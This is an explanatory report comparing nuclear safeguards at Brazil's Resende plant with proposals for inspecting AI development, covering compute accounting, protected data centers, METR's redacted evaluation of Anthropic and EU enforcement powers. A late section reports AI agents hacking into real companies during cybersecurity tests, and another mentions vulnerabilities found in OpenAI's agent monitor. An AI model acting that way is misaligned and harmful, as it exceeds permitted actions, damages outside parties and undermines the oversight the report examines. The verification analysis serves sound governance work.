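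In place of the protocol, a separate US-Saudi safeguards agreement gives the IAEA extra rights at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. Saudi Arabia will describe the buildings there, related research, the manufacture of equipment connected with the deal, and its fuel-cycle plans for ten years. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take samples. These terms follow the protocol closely, but they don't give inspectors access to other locations. If a visit to a covered site does not settle a question, the governments promise only to consult the agency on how to resolve it.

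| | Additional Protocol | Brazil today | US-Saudi arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Declared, with yearly output | Outside regular inspection | Apparently outside, if purely Saudi |
| Centrifuge workshops | Declared and open to visits | Not declared | Declared if connected with the deal |
| Short-notice visits to other buildings on a site | Yes | No general right | At covered sites |
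| Places the state has not declared | Visits for sampling on request | Special inspections only | Special inspections only, apparently |
| Second inspectorate | Only in Europe | ABACC | None |

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the agreement "a very satisfactory outcome" on 18 November, according to Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026). He said the two governments had asked the agency in October to start implementing the safeguards, and that it would have access to any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing sites in the kingdom. The Arms Control Association, which examined the text, thinks the agency's extra rights apply only at the covered sites, as does AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The text that the Trump administration submitted to Congress supports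 this narrower view, though Grossi also mentioned additional measures that Saudi Arabia had accepted voluntarily. He has good reason to be pleased either way, since the agency is getting more than the basic agreement provides and cannot compel any country to sign an Additional Protocol.

AGSI expected the deal to take effect in December 2026, although the new Congress could still make it difficult to carry out. President Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, but the text does not include that condition.

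The Saudi arrangement makes it harder to justify the American request that Brazil sign the protocol. Washington has urged Brazil to sign since at least 2004, but it has now agreed to help Saudi Arabia, which has no protocol, explore enrichment. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did. Brazil's constitution bans nuclear weapons, and no Brazilian leader has made a comparable threat in decades. The arrangement could also weaken the suppliers' guideline. The guideline's exception for "appropriate safeguards agreements" approved by the IAEA's board was meant for ABACC, but a government could argue that the Saudi arrangement qualifies too. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration's public assessment of the deal does not discuss the possible effects of departing from the guideline.

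The Saudi terms also offer Brazil a way to do more without signing the protocol. In 2012 three specialists, David Jonas, John Carlson and Richard Goorevich, suggested that Brazil and Argentina could adopt its key elements in this way. Brazil could, for instance, declare its centrifuge production and allow short-notice visits to the workshops, covering whatever the navy wants to hide. The IAEA could then check whether machines were missing, which it cannot do now. It still could not draw the broader conclusion, because that requires a protocol in force.

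## Inspecting AI development: which parts of the Resende arrangement carry over

No treaty yet sends inspectors into the data centers where companies train AI models. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed a safety accord that includes independent audits, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and other governments are not parties to it. For now, whether a compromise like the one at Resende could work for AI is a question about proposals. Several appeared in 2025 and 2026, and many borrow from the IAEA.

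The motive for inspections is similar for nuclear technology and AI. A government might require its AI companies to test whether a new model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and to hold the model back if it would. Its companies would then be at a disadvantage if a rival government only pretended to do the same.

### What the proposals borrow from nuclear inspection

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, is one of the most detailed proposals. It adapts a framework the IAEA uses. Governments or companies would confidentially declare their large groups of AI chips (the specialized processors that do the calculations) and what they used them for. Inspectors would have to establish four things: that developers trained and ran their models as declared, that those models follow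 the agreed rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that nobody is hiding large numbers of chips elsewhere.

Checking declared work resembles weighing and sampling cylinders at an enrichment plant. Undeclared work on declared chips is like undeclared feed in a declared cascade. Hidden chips are like a hidden enrichment plant, which the Additional Protocol is meant to help inspectors find. Baker and colleagues point out that a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of the four checks, so careful accounting at known data centers does little good if a government can easily hide others.

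The plan for protecting AI secrets differs from Brazil's, which hid the centrifuges behind panels. Developers would declare their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data and training code, but the declarations would go only into protected computers. In one version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it knows the tests run honestly. The inspected side controls the room around them, searches people as they leave and limits how much data can get out, perhaps to a single pass or fail. It might also have to enclose the room in metal to block radio signals.

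In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a similar "mutually verified data center", along with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. They note that the openness that would prove a state is keeping an agreement may also make that state less secure. They judge that AI agreements resembling older deals on civilian nuclear energy, such as those to share knowledge or equipment, are about as easy to verify as those deals were. They rate rules on what data centers compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious work.

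Other proposals rely more on promises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would oblige its inspection agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", wording that closely follows the IAEA's safeguards agreements. It adds criminal penalties for staff who leak. It also lets the United States and China each run their own compliance checks, so rivals would inspect each other, as Brazil and Argentina do through ABACC. In 2004 the IAEA already had a duty to protect Brazil's secrets, but Brazil covered the centrifuges anyway, and AI companies might well react the same way.

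Almost everyone working on AI inspections accepts that they have to protect secrets. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board wants ways to verify claims about AI without undermining confidentiality or competitive interests. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could do this, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's methods one by one to see what they offer.

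The abstracts of the two large 2025 reports do not mention Resende. Baker and colleagues also leave it out when they introduce their framework, citing the IAEA's general system and arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which escorts accompanied inspectors everywhere. Resende is in some ways a better comparison, because Brazil, like an AI company, said it was worried about commercial rivals.

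### Which part is the covered machine

An inspector could look at a data center's chips, power supply and network cables without learning much. Baker and colleagues explain that chips are the best thing to count because large-scale AI needs thousands of them, they take up a lot of space, and they have few other uses. Heavy electricity use is also hard to hide, but everyone uses electricity. Data and algorithms take up almost no room, so they are easier to hide. The location of the chips is less sensitive than the model weights, since a competitor can use stolen weights directly and gains little from an address. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

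AI inspectors would have one advantage over the IAEA at Resende. The IAEA's usual approach gave it no way to confirm how much work a Brazilian centrifuge could do, whereas Nvidia sells its AI chips openly and publishes what they can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites one of Nvidia's datasheets. Inspectors could buy a chip of the same model and test it, but they could not do this with a chip that a company designs only for itself.

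Power and network readings would serve roughly the same purpose as pipe measurements in a cascade hall. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for signs of undeclared work, such as declared training that seems strangely slow, chips that draw more power than that training needs, or a detailed pattern of power use that doesn't fit it. Devices on the cables could also record a random sample of the data that chips exchange.

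*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data center's chips and the outside world. This resembles the "perimeter control" that the IAEA thought cumbersome for centrifuge plants, but it suits data centers better because most of what enters and leaves them is data on a few cables. The proposal would not help find undeclared chips, which are outside its scope.

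Weights, training code and methods would correspond to the covered centrifuge, but the match is not exact. Brazil kept the centrifuges at Resende secret, but enriched uranium from INB is much like anyone else's, so Brazil had no commercial reason to stop inspectors from weighing and sampling it. An AI company's product is the trained model, and the model's weights are among the company's most valuable secrets. If the company keeps them from inspectors, the inspectors lose the kind of check that works best at Resende, sampling the product.

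This is why Baker's and Harack's teams both want protected computers. Inspectors would still test the product, but it would stay inside the computers and they would learn only the result. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the go/no-go test on a cascade pipe. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has already run confidential safety tests of this sort in a pilot with Anthropic, an American AI company, and the nonprofit OpenMined. Anthropic took part willingly, so the pilot is better evidence that such tests can be run than that they would stop a determined cheat.

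### A compute balance

Inspectors could try to account for calculations much as they account for uranium. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. Over some period,

unexplained FLOP = N × r × u × t − D

where N is the number of chips, r is the most FLOP a chip can do in a second, u is the share of that maximum the chips achieve, t is the time in seconds, and D is the amount the declared work needed.

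If 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second run at 40% of their maximum for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), together they do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the declared work explains 95% of that, about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is left over. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the European Commission can change. The unexplained 5% would be enough to train a model above that threshold. It equals the work of 5,000 of the chips over the same 90 days, which Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale.

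As with enrichment, the same percentage hides more in a bigger plant:

| Chips | FLOP in 90 days | 5% of it | Share needed to hide 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.32% |

To detect 10^25 missing FLOP under the IAEA's three-standard-deviation rule, inspectors would need to measure computation with a standard deviation of about 1% for 100,000 chips and 0.1% for a million. The IAEA expects about 0.2% at enrichment plants, but there it can weigh the material and analyze samples in laboratories.

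Inspectors cannot weigh FLOPs, so they would have to estimate most of the terms in the equation. The share of the maximum that chips achieve, u, is probably the biggest problem. If the operator reports 40% and the true figure is 42%, that difference alone produces the missing 5%. The speed r also depends on the precision of the numbers the chip works with. In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues use almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second for an Nvidia H100, but the chip does only about half that many with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Chips running at 40% leave more than half their capacity unused for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for data, and this idle capacity makes low output hard to interpret, as it did at Resende in 2022.

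Checking D, the declared work, is more promising. Inspectors could pick random segments of a training run and repeat them on their own chips to see whether the results match, much as they pick cylinders at random. Repeated calculations do not always match, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Baker and colleagues find six such obstacles when a finished model is running, and think fairly simple methods could remove each one. They worry more about a developer who fakes the record of a run that never took place, which would require further tests to expose.

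Timing matters more for computing than for uranium. If inspectors miss a theft of uranium in March, the December inventory will still show the shortfall. Computing leaves no stock to count afterward, so somebody has to measure it while it happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data center inspections as "currently deployable", but adds that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. The Hexapartite scheme's occasional surprise visits would be of little use for a compute balance unless sealed instruments kept recording between them.

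### Copies leave no deficit

The yearly material balance at Resende is good at detecting the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 from the plant. Even a perfect compute balance would not show where a model's weights had gone, because copying them leaves the original in place.

A copy of a model is also small. Baker and colleagues use the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, these take up 140 gigabytes. In the same estimate, they price a two-terabyte drive, which would hold fourteen copies, at $90. A recorder on the data center's outside network link might show a large unexplained transfer, but it would not detect a drive carried out in somebody's bag.

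Whoever has the copy still needs chips to run it. Good compute accounting might find them if they use thousands of chips, but probably not if they use a few. Baker and colleagues accept that their methods do not necessarily cover small-scale use, and say it is unclear whether advanced AI has to run at scale to be dangerous. By contrast, the IAEA has a rough idea of how much uranium is enough for a bomb.

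### Efficiency that nobody declares

An AI developer can understate how efficient its training methods are, much as a plant operator can understate how well its centrifuges perform. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply the FLOP used in training by the gain from better methods and call the product "effective compute". Inspectors can estimate the FLOP by counting chips and hours, but they can't estimate the gain that way.

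MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from an American AI safety institute, cites the standard estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose secret methods are a year ahead could do with 10^25 FLOP what inspectors would expect to take 3 × 10^25. The published estimates for Brazil's centrifuges also happen to span a factor of three, but AI developers may add that much uncertainty every year.

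The same post puts the recent rate at 16- to 60-fold a year. This is the rate at which developers catch up with abilities others have already reached, and it includes improvements made after the main training. It is a poor guide to how far ahead the leading company's secrets put it. It matters for a treaty, though, because a limit of 10^25 FLOP would soon allow models that could not have been trained within it when governments agreed on it.

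Much of the gain in training efficiency may come from data rather than programming. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were about a million times smaller than the EU threshold, so the proportions may differ for leading models. If they are similar, inspectors who examined only a company's code would miss most of its advantage.

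There is a good argument that counting chips would still limit what anyone could build, even with secret methods. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes work by MIT researchers, who found that most of the gains in the last decade came from innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows. Innovations that help equally at any size gave less than a tenfold gain in total. If that is right, a developer with few chips would get little out of even a very good secret method.

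In November 2026 outsiders got an unusual look at OpenAI's hidden efficiency when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's perplexity figures for models going back to 2022. Perplexity, or "loss" in its logarithmic form, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, by practicing on enormous amounts of it. Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

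The curve alone does not show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from more computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains, rather than more computing, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the more mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and trained on more chips.

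That explanation would make the jump look like a one-time event, but it should not reassure an inspector. Inspectors could have seen the extra chips at work, but not the research that accumulated for two years before it went into a model, and no balance of any kind would have recorded that research. An enrichment operator with better centrifuges at least has to build them. The data should also be read with some caution, because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small sample of its own code and changed how its models divide text into pieces along the way. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

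A model's loss might give inspectors the capacity figure they lack. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI has published its loss curve, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, so loss is a trade secret too. But an inspector could measure a model's loss inside a protected computer and report only whether it had passed the limit, which would reveal much less than OpenAI's published curve.

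A loss limit would still leave a large gap, because pretraining loss does not measure the gains developers get afterward from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that Anthropic expects a limit on pretraining to push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

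### Private owners and no opening date

Brazil's government could negotiate for everyone involved at Resende, because the state owned both the plant and the centrifuges. With AI, one private company may run the data center, another may own the model, and a third, with secrets of its own, may supply the chips. A treaty would bind governments, and each would have to require these companies by law to accept inspections. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors who found a violation might not know whether to blame the owner of the data center, its customer or the government behind them. They suggest requiring both the owners and their governments to report violations, so that failing to report one would count against them.

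The IAEA could wait in 2004 because Brazil had promised not to start the plant without an agreement. AI data centers are already running, and companies have made no comparable promise about opening new ones. A company that disliked the terms could keep training models during prolonged talks. AI companies have already withheld some evidence from outside evaluators.

Chips could give inspectors some of the leverage they lack. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive confirmation that their owner is following the rules, something like a start-up permit that keeps expiring. But a government that could refuse the confirmation could also cripple a rival's industry, so some proposals would require several parties to agree before anyone used that power. The relevant security features are also unreliable. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws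 in them in 2024, across its own chips and AMD's. If existing AI chips proved too weak to trust, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

A simpler option is to make access to new chips conditional on inspection. Few companies can make the best chips, and a government that controls their export could block sales to a country that keeps inspectors out. This would work best against countries that depend on imports, and hardly at all against the United States.

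### The case for and against checking from outside

Supporters of checks from outside the machine can point out that such checks collect the information companies have least reason to guard. Engineers could fit power meters and network recorders to chips already in use, and inspections of the buildings that house them could begin now. Companies that would never let a foreign inspector read their training code might accept a meter on the power cable, as Brazil accepted extra cameras and seals in return for keeping its panels.

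A device that records traffic between chips could also be used to steal that traffic or sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, published designs, take apart a random sample of the devices and keep them off the internet. A precise enough power meter might reveal something about how a company trains its models, even if nobody has tampered with it. None of this equipment is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical checks until there is much more research.

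Hidden sites are another difficulty. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, which is more than the Additional Protocol requires for centrifuges.

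The most serious objection is that the amount of computing is only an indirect measure of danger. In an enrichment plant, a reading of 90% uranium-235 clearly indicates weapons-grade material, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP may produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining compute anyway, on the grounds that AI safety is not yet understood well enough for a better standard. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that a rule on FLOP may fail to capture what governments care about.

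Outside checks therefore suit an agreement that limits how much computing each side may do, as long as governments revise the limit often to allow for better methods. They suit an agreement that limits what models may be able to do much less well, because inspectors would have to test the models themselves. The equivalent at Resende would have been a sealed test of how much separative work a covered centrifuge can do, and no published account of the talks mentions Brazil offering one.

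The reported Resende terms were looser for existing machines than for later ones, and that approach might transfer quite directly to an AI agreement. The agreement could accept external meters on existing chips and require the next generation to have security features that both sides have examined. It would also need a public deadline and public reports on whether each side had met it, neither of which Resende has had.

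## Evidence withheld from AI evaluators and regulators, 2025 to 2026

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work, mostly on terms the companies set. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest parallel to the panels at Resende. METR, a nonprofit, studied how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic showed METR a great deal of internal data, but before METR published its report on 5 November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

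### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and how much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. The second question matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could keep speeding up progress. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

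*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used for training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. The equivalent at Resende would have been the navy's own performance figures for its centrifuges. No published account reports that inspectors received those figures.

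METR saw more than the IAEA's inspectors did but took fewer measurements of its own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. IAEA inspectors weigh the cylinders themselves, whereas METR relied on the company's records and conversations with the people who kept them. A company that wanted to mislead METR about an unreleased model could probably have done so.

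METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team members did not fully agree. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

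The best public evidence for this is a comparison of benchmark scores. Anthropic combines results from many tests into one index, following a method from the research group Epoch AI, and METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

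The benchmarks are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also based its overall judgment on evidence that readers cannot see. That evidence seems to have helped more to rule out a very small speed-up than to make the estimate more precise, since METR's final range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower than the benchmark range, although the two ranges measure somewhat different things.

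### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says it is hard even to characterize some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic asked it to leave out.

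The reason is plausible, because a rival that knew how much Anthropic gains from better methods, or what it expects from its next model, could better judge where to direct its own effort. But almost any useful detail about AI research could speed up another developer, so the same reason could justify withholding almost any of them, and Anthropic alone decided how to apply it. The company also had other motives for caution. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, however, it would probably have tried to suppress the headline finding, and METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

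According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended the missing details as commercially sensitive. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by the radio station WGAU, reports that he also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That would make more evidence public, but the company would again choose what to include.

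Readers can verify fairly little. Anyone can benchmark the models Anthropic has released, but Mowshowitz points out that on those alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models weaken that argument, but outsiders cannot rerun those tests. Readers also have to take METR's word that growth in computing does not explain the acceleration and that no bottleneck was holding Anthropic back. The second finding may matter most for predicting what comes next, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

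The panels at Resende hid parts of the centrifuges from the inspectors, whereas METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from public view. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the IAEA's normal practice, since the agency keeps what its inspectors learn confidential and publishes only general findings. Governments can accept this partly because uranium accounting produces numbers with known margins of error. METR's verdict is harder to take on trust, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Anthropic's arrangement was better than Brazil's in one respect. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, while the terms at Resende remain confidential.

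### What the access was still worth

METR's access let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

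The difference between "just below two" and "not yet two" is small, but two was the number Anthropic chose to mention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect that they had.

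Anthropic also refused one check outright. METR had planned to examine how the company divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could only record the cancellation. Brazil, by contrast, had to offer the IAEA an alternative when it refused to show its centrifuges.

Anthropic did not need METR's approval, whereas the IAEA at least had Brazil's promise to wait for an agreement. METR could only publish its complaints or stop working with the company. It notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

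Anthropic has redacted less even under stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that the company could have vetoed their review but did not, and that it redacted nothing. They worked only from an internal version of the risk report and did not have the access to research data that METR later had. How much a company hides may therefore depend less on its rights to withhold information than on how much the evaluators have learned, in which case wider access will tend to lead to more redactions.

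Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. McCandlish said the study of research speed began earlier and is separate from this program. Mowshowitz welcomed the study but wants Congress, which can demand evidence while METR cannot, to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

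The research groups METR and Redwood Research have also tested the system that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI. In three weeks they found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny, whereas inspectors at an enrichment plant would return to check.

### The European Commission's powers

Until August 2026, European regulators who wanted to examine an advanced model mostly had to rely on companies to volunteer access, a dependence described in The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that the Commission's AI Office and its outside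 evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the leading models, including Mythos. The Commission promised a blueprint for structured access, which suggests that it and the companies had not settled how such access should work.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it can require a company to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order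 a company to restrict sales of a model or withdraw it. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations and is adding 38 people to the AI Office.

The EU AI Act protects trade secrets mainly by requiring officials and outside experts to keep what they learn confidential, including source code. Trade secrets limit what a developer must tell other companies that build products on its model, but the Act does not list them as a ground for refusing the Commission. The IAEA took much the same position on Brazil's centrifuges in 2004. A company can still propose a less revealing method, since the Act lets the Commission talk to a developer about its internal testing before demanding access. Testing a model through its ordinary interface would also keep the weights hidden.

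The Commission does not license models, so it cannot block a release in advance. It can pull a model from the market afterward, which is a stronger power than any the IAEA could have used against Resende. It has had that power for only four months, and it is not yet clear how it will respond when a company claims that a request goes too far.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first test of these powers may come from incidents during the companies' own experiments. On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had just disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported a similar attack days earlier. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European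 Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials said both companies had briefed them, according to another of Foo's reports that day. Both accounts can be true, because the officials did not say whether the briefings came before the announcements.

By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web summarized. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

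Some lawyers say the Act does not apply to such tests because it excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. That exclusion would fit a laboratory test of an unreleased model, but it does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is plainly outside the laboratory. The lawyers could answer that the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do, and that these were simulations that went wrong. Their argument is weaker for any model already on sale when its developer ran the test. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission when they know that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release, so it does not leave out unreleased models entirely.

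If the lawyers are right, the legislature has already decided what the regulator may not see, so a company would not need to negotiate over it. Oversight would then resemble inspection in a country without an Additional Protocol, where full safeguards begin only when uranium enters a plant. METR's study suggests this gap could be large for AI, because the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff use may already be speeding up work on the next ones.

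### Governments and independent checks

At Resende, the Brazilian state owned the secret and covered the centrifuges. The closest parallel in AI is China's 2021 Data Security Law, which forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. The law covers every industry and does not mention AI inspections, but a Chinese developer could cite it to refuse a foreign regulator's request for training records.

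A company can also deny that a regulator has authority over it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days, the authority used its power to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The questions were about privacy, not the safety of the model.

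The evidence that Washington has shielded American developers in this way is weaker. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that an Anthropic representative told members of the European Parliament that the company was working with the US government on a sustainable framework for customers and governments around the world. This suggests that Washington has a say in what foreign governments get, but does not show that American officials kept Mythos from European regulators.

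On 30 November 2026 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international commitment, the "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check that AI developers are managing the risks. He wants it agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also offers companies the help of Britain's AI Security Institute in evaluating their models, which for now is voluntary. The government has not said who would choose the experts, what developers could withhold from them, or what would happen if the experts were not satisfied. The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
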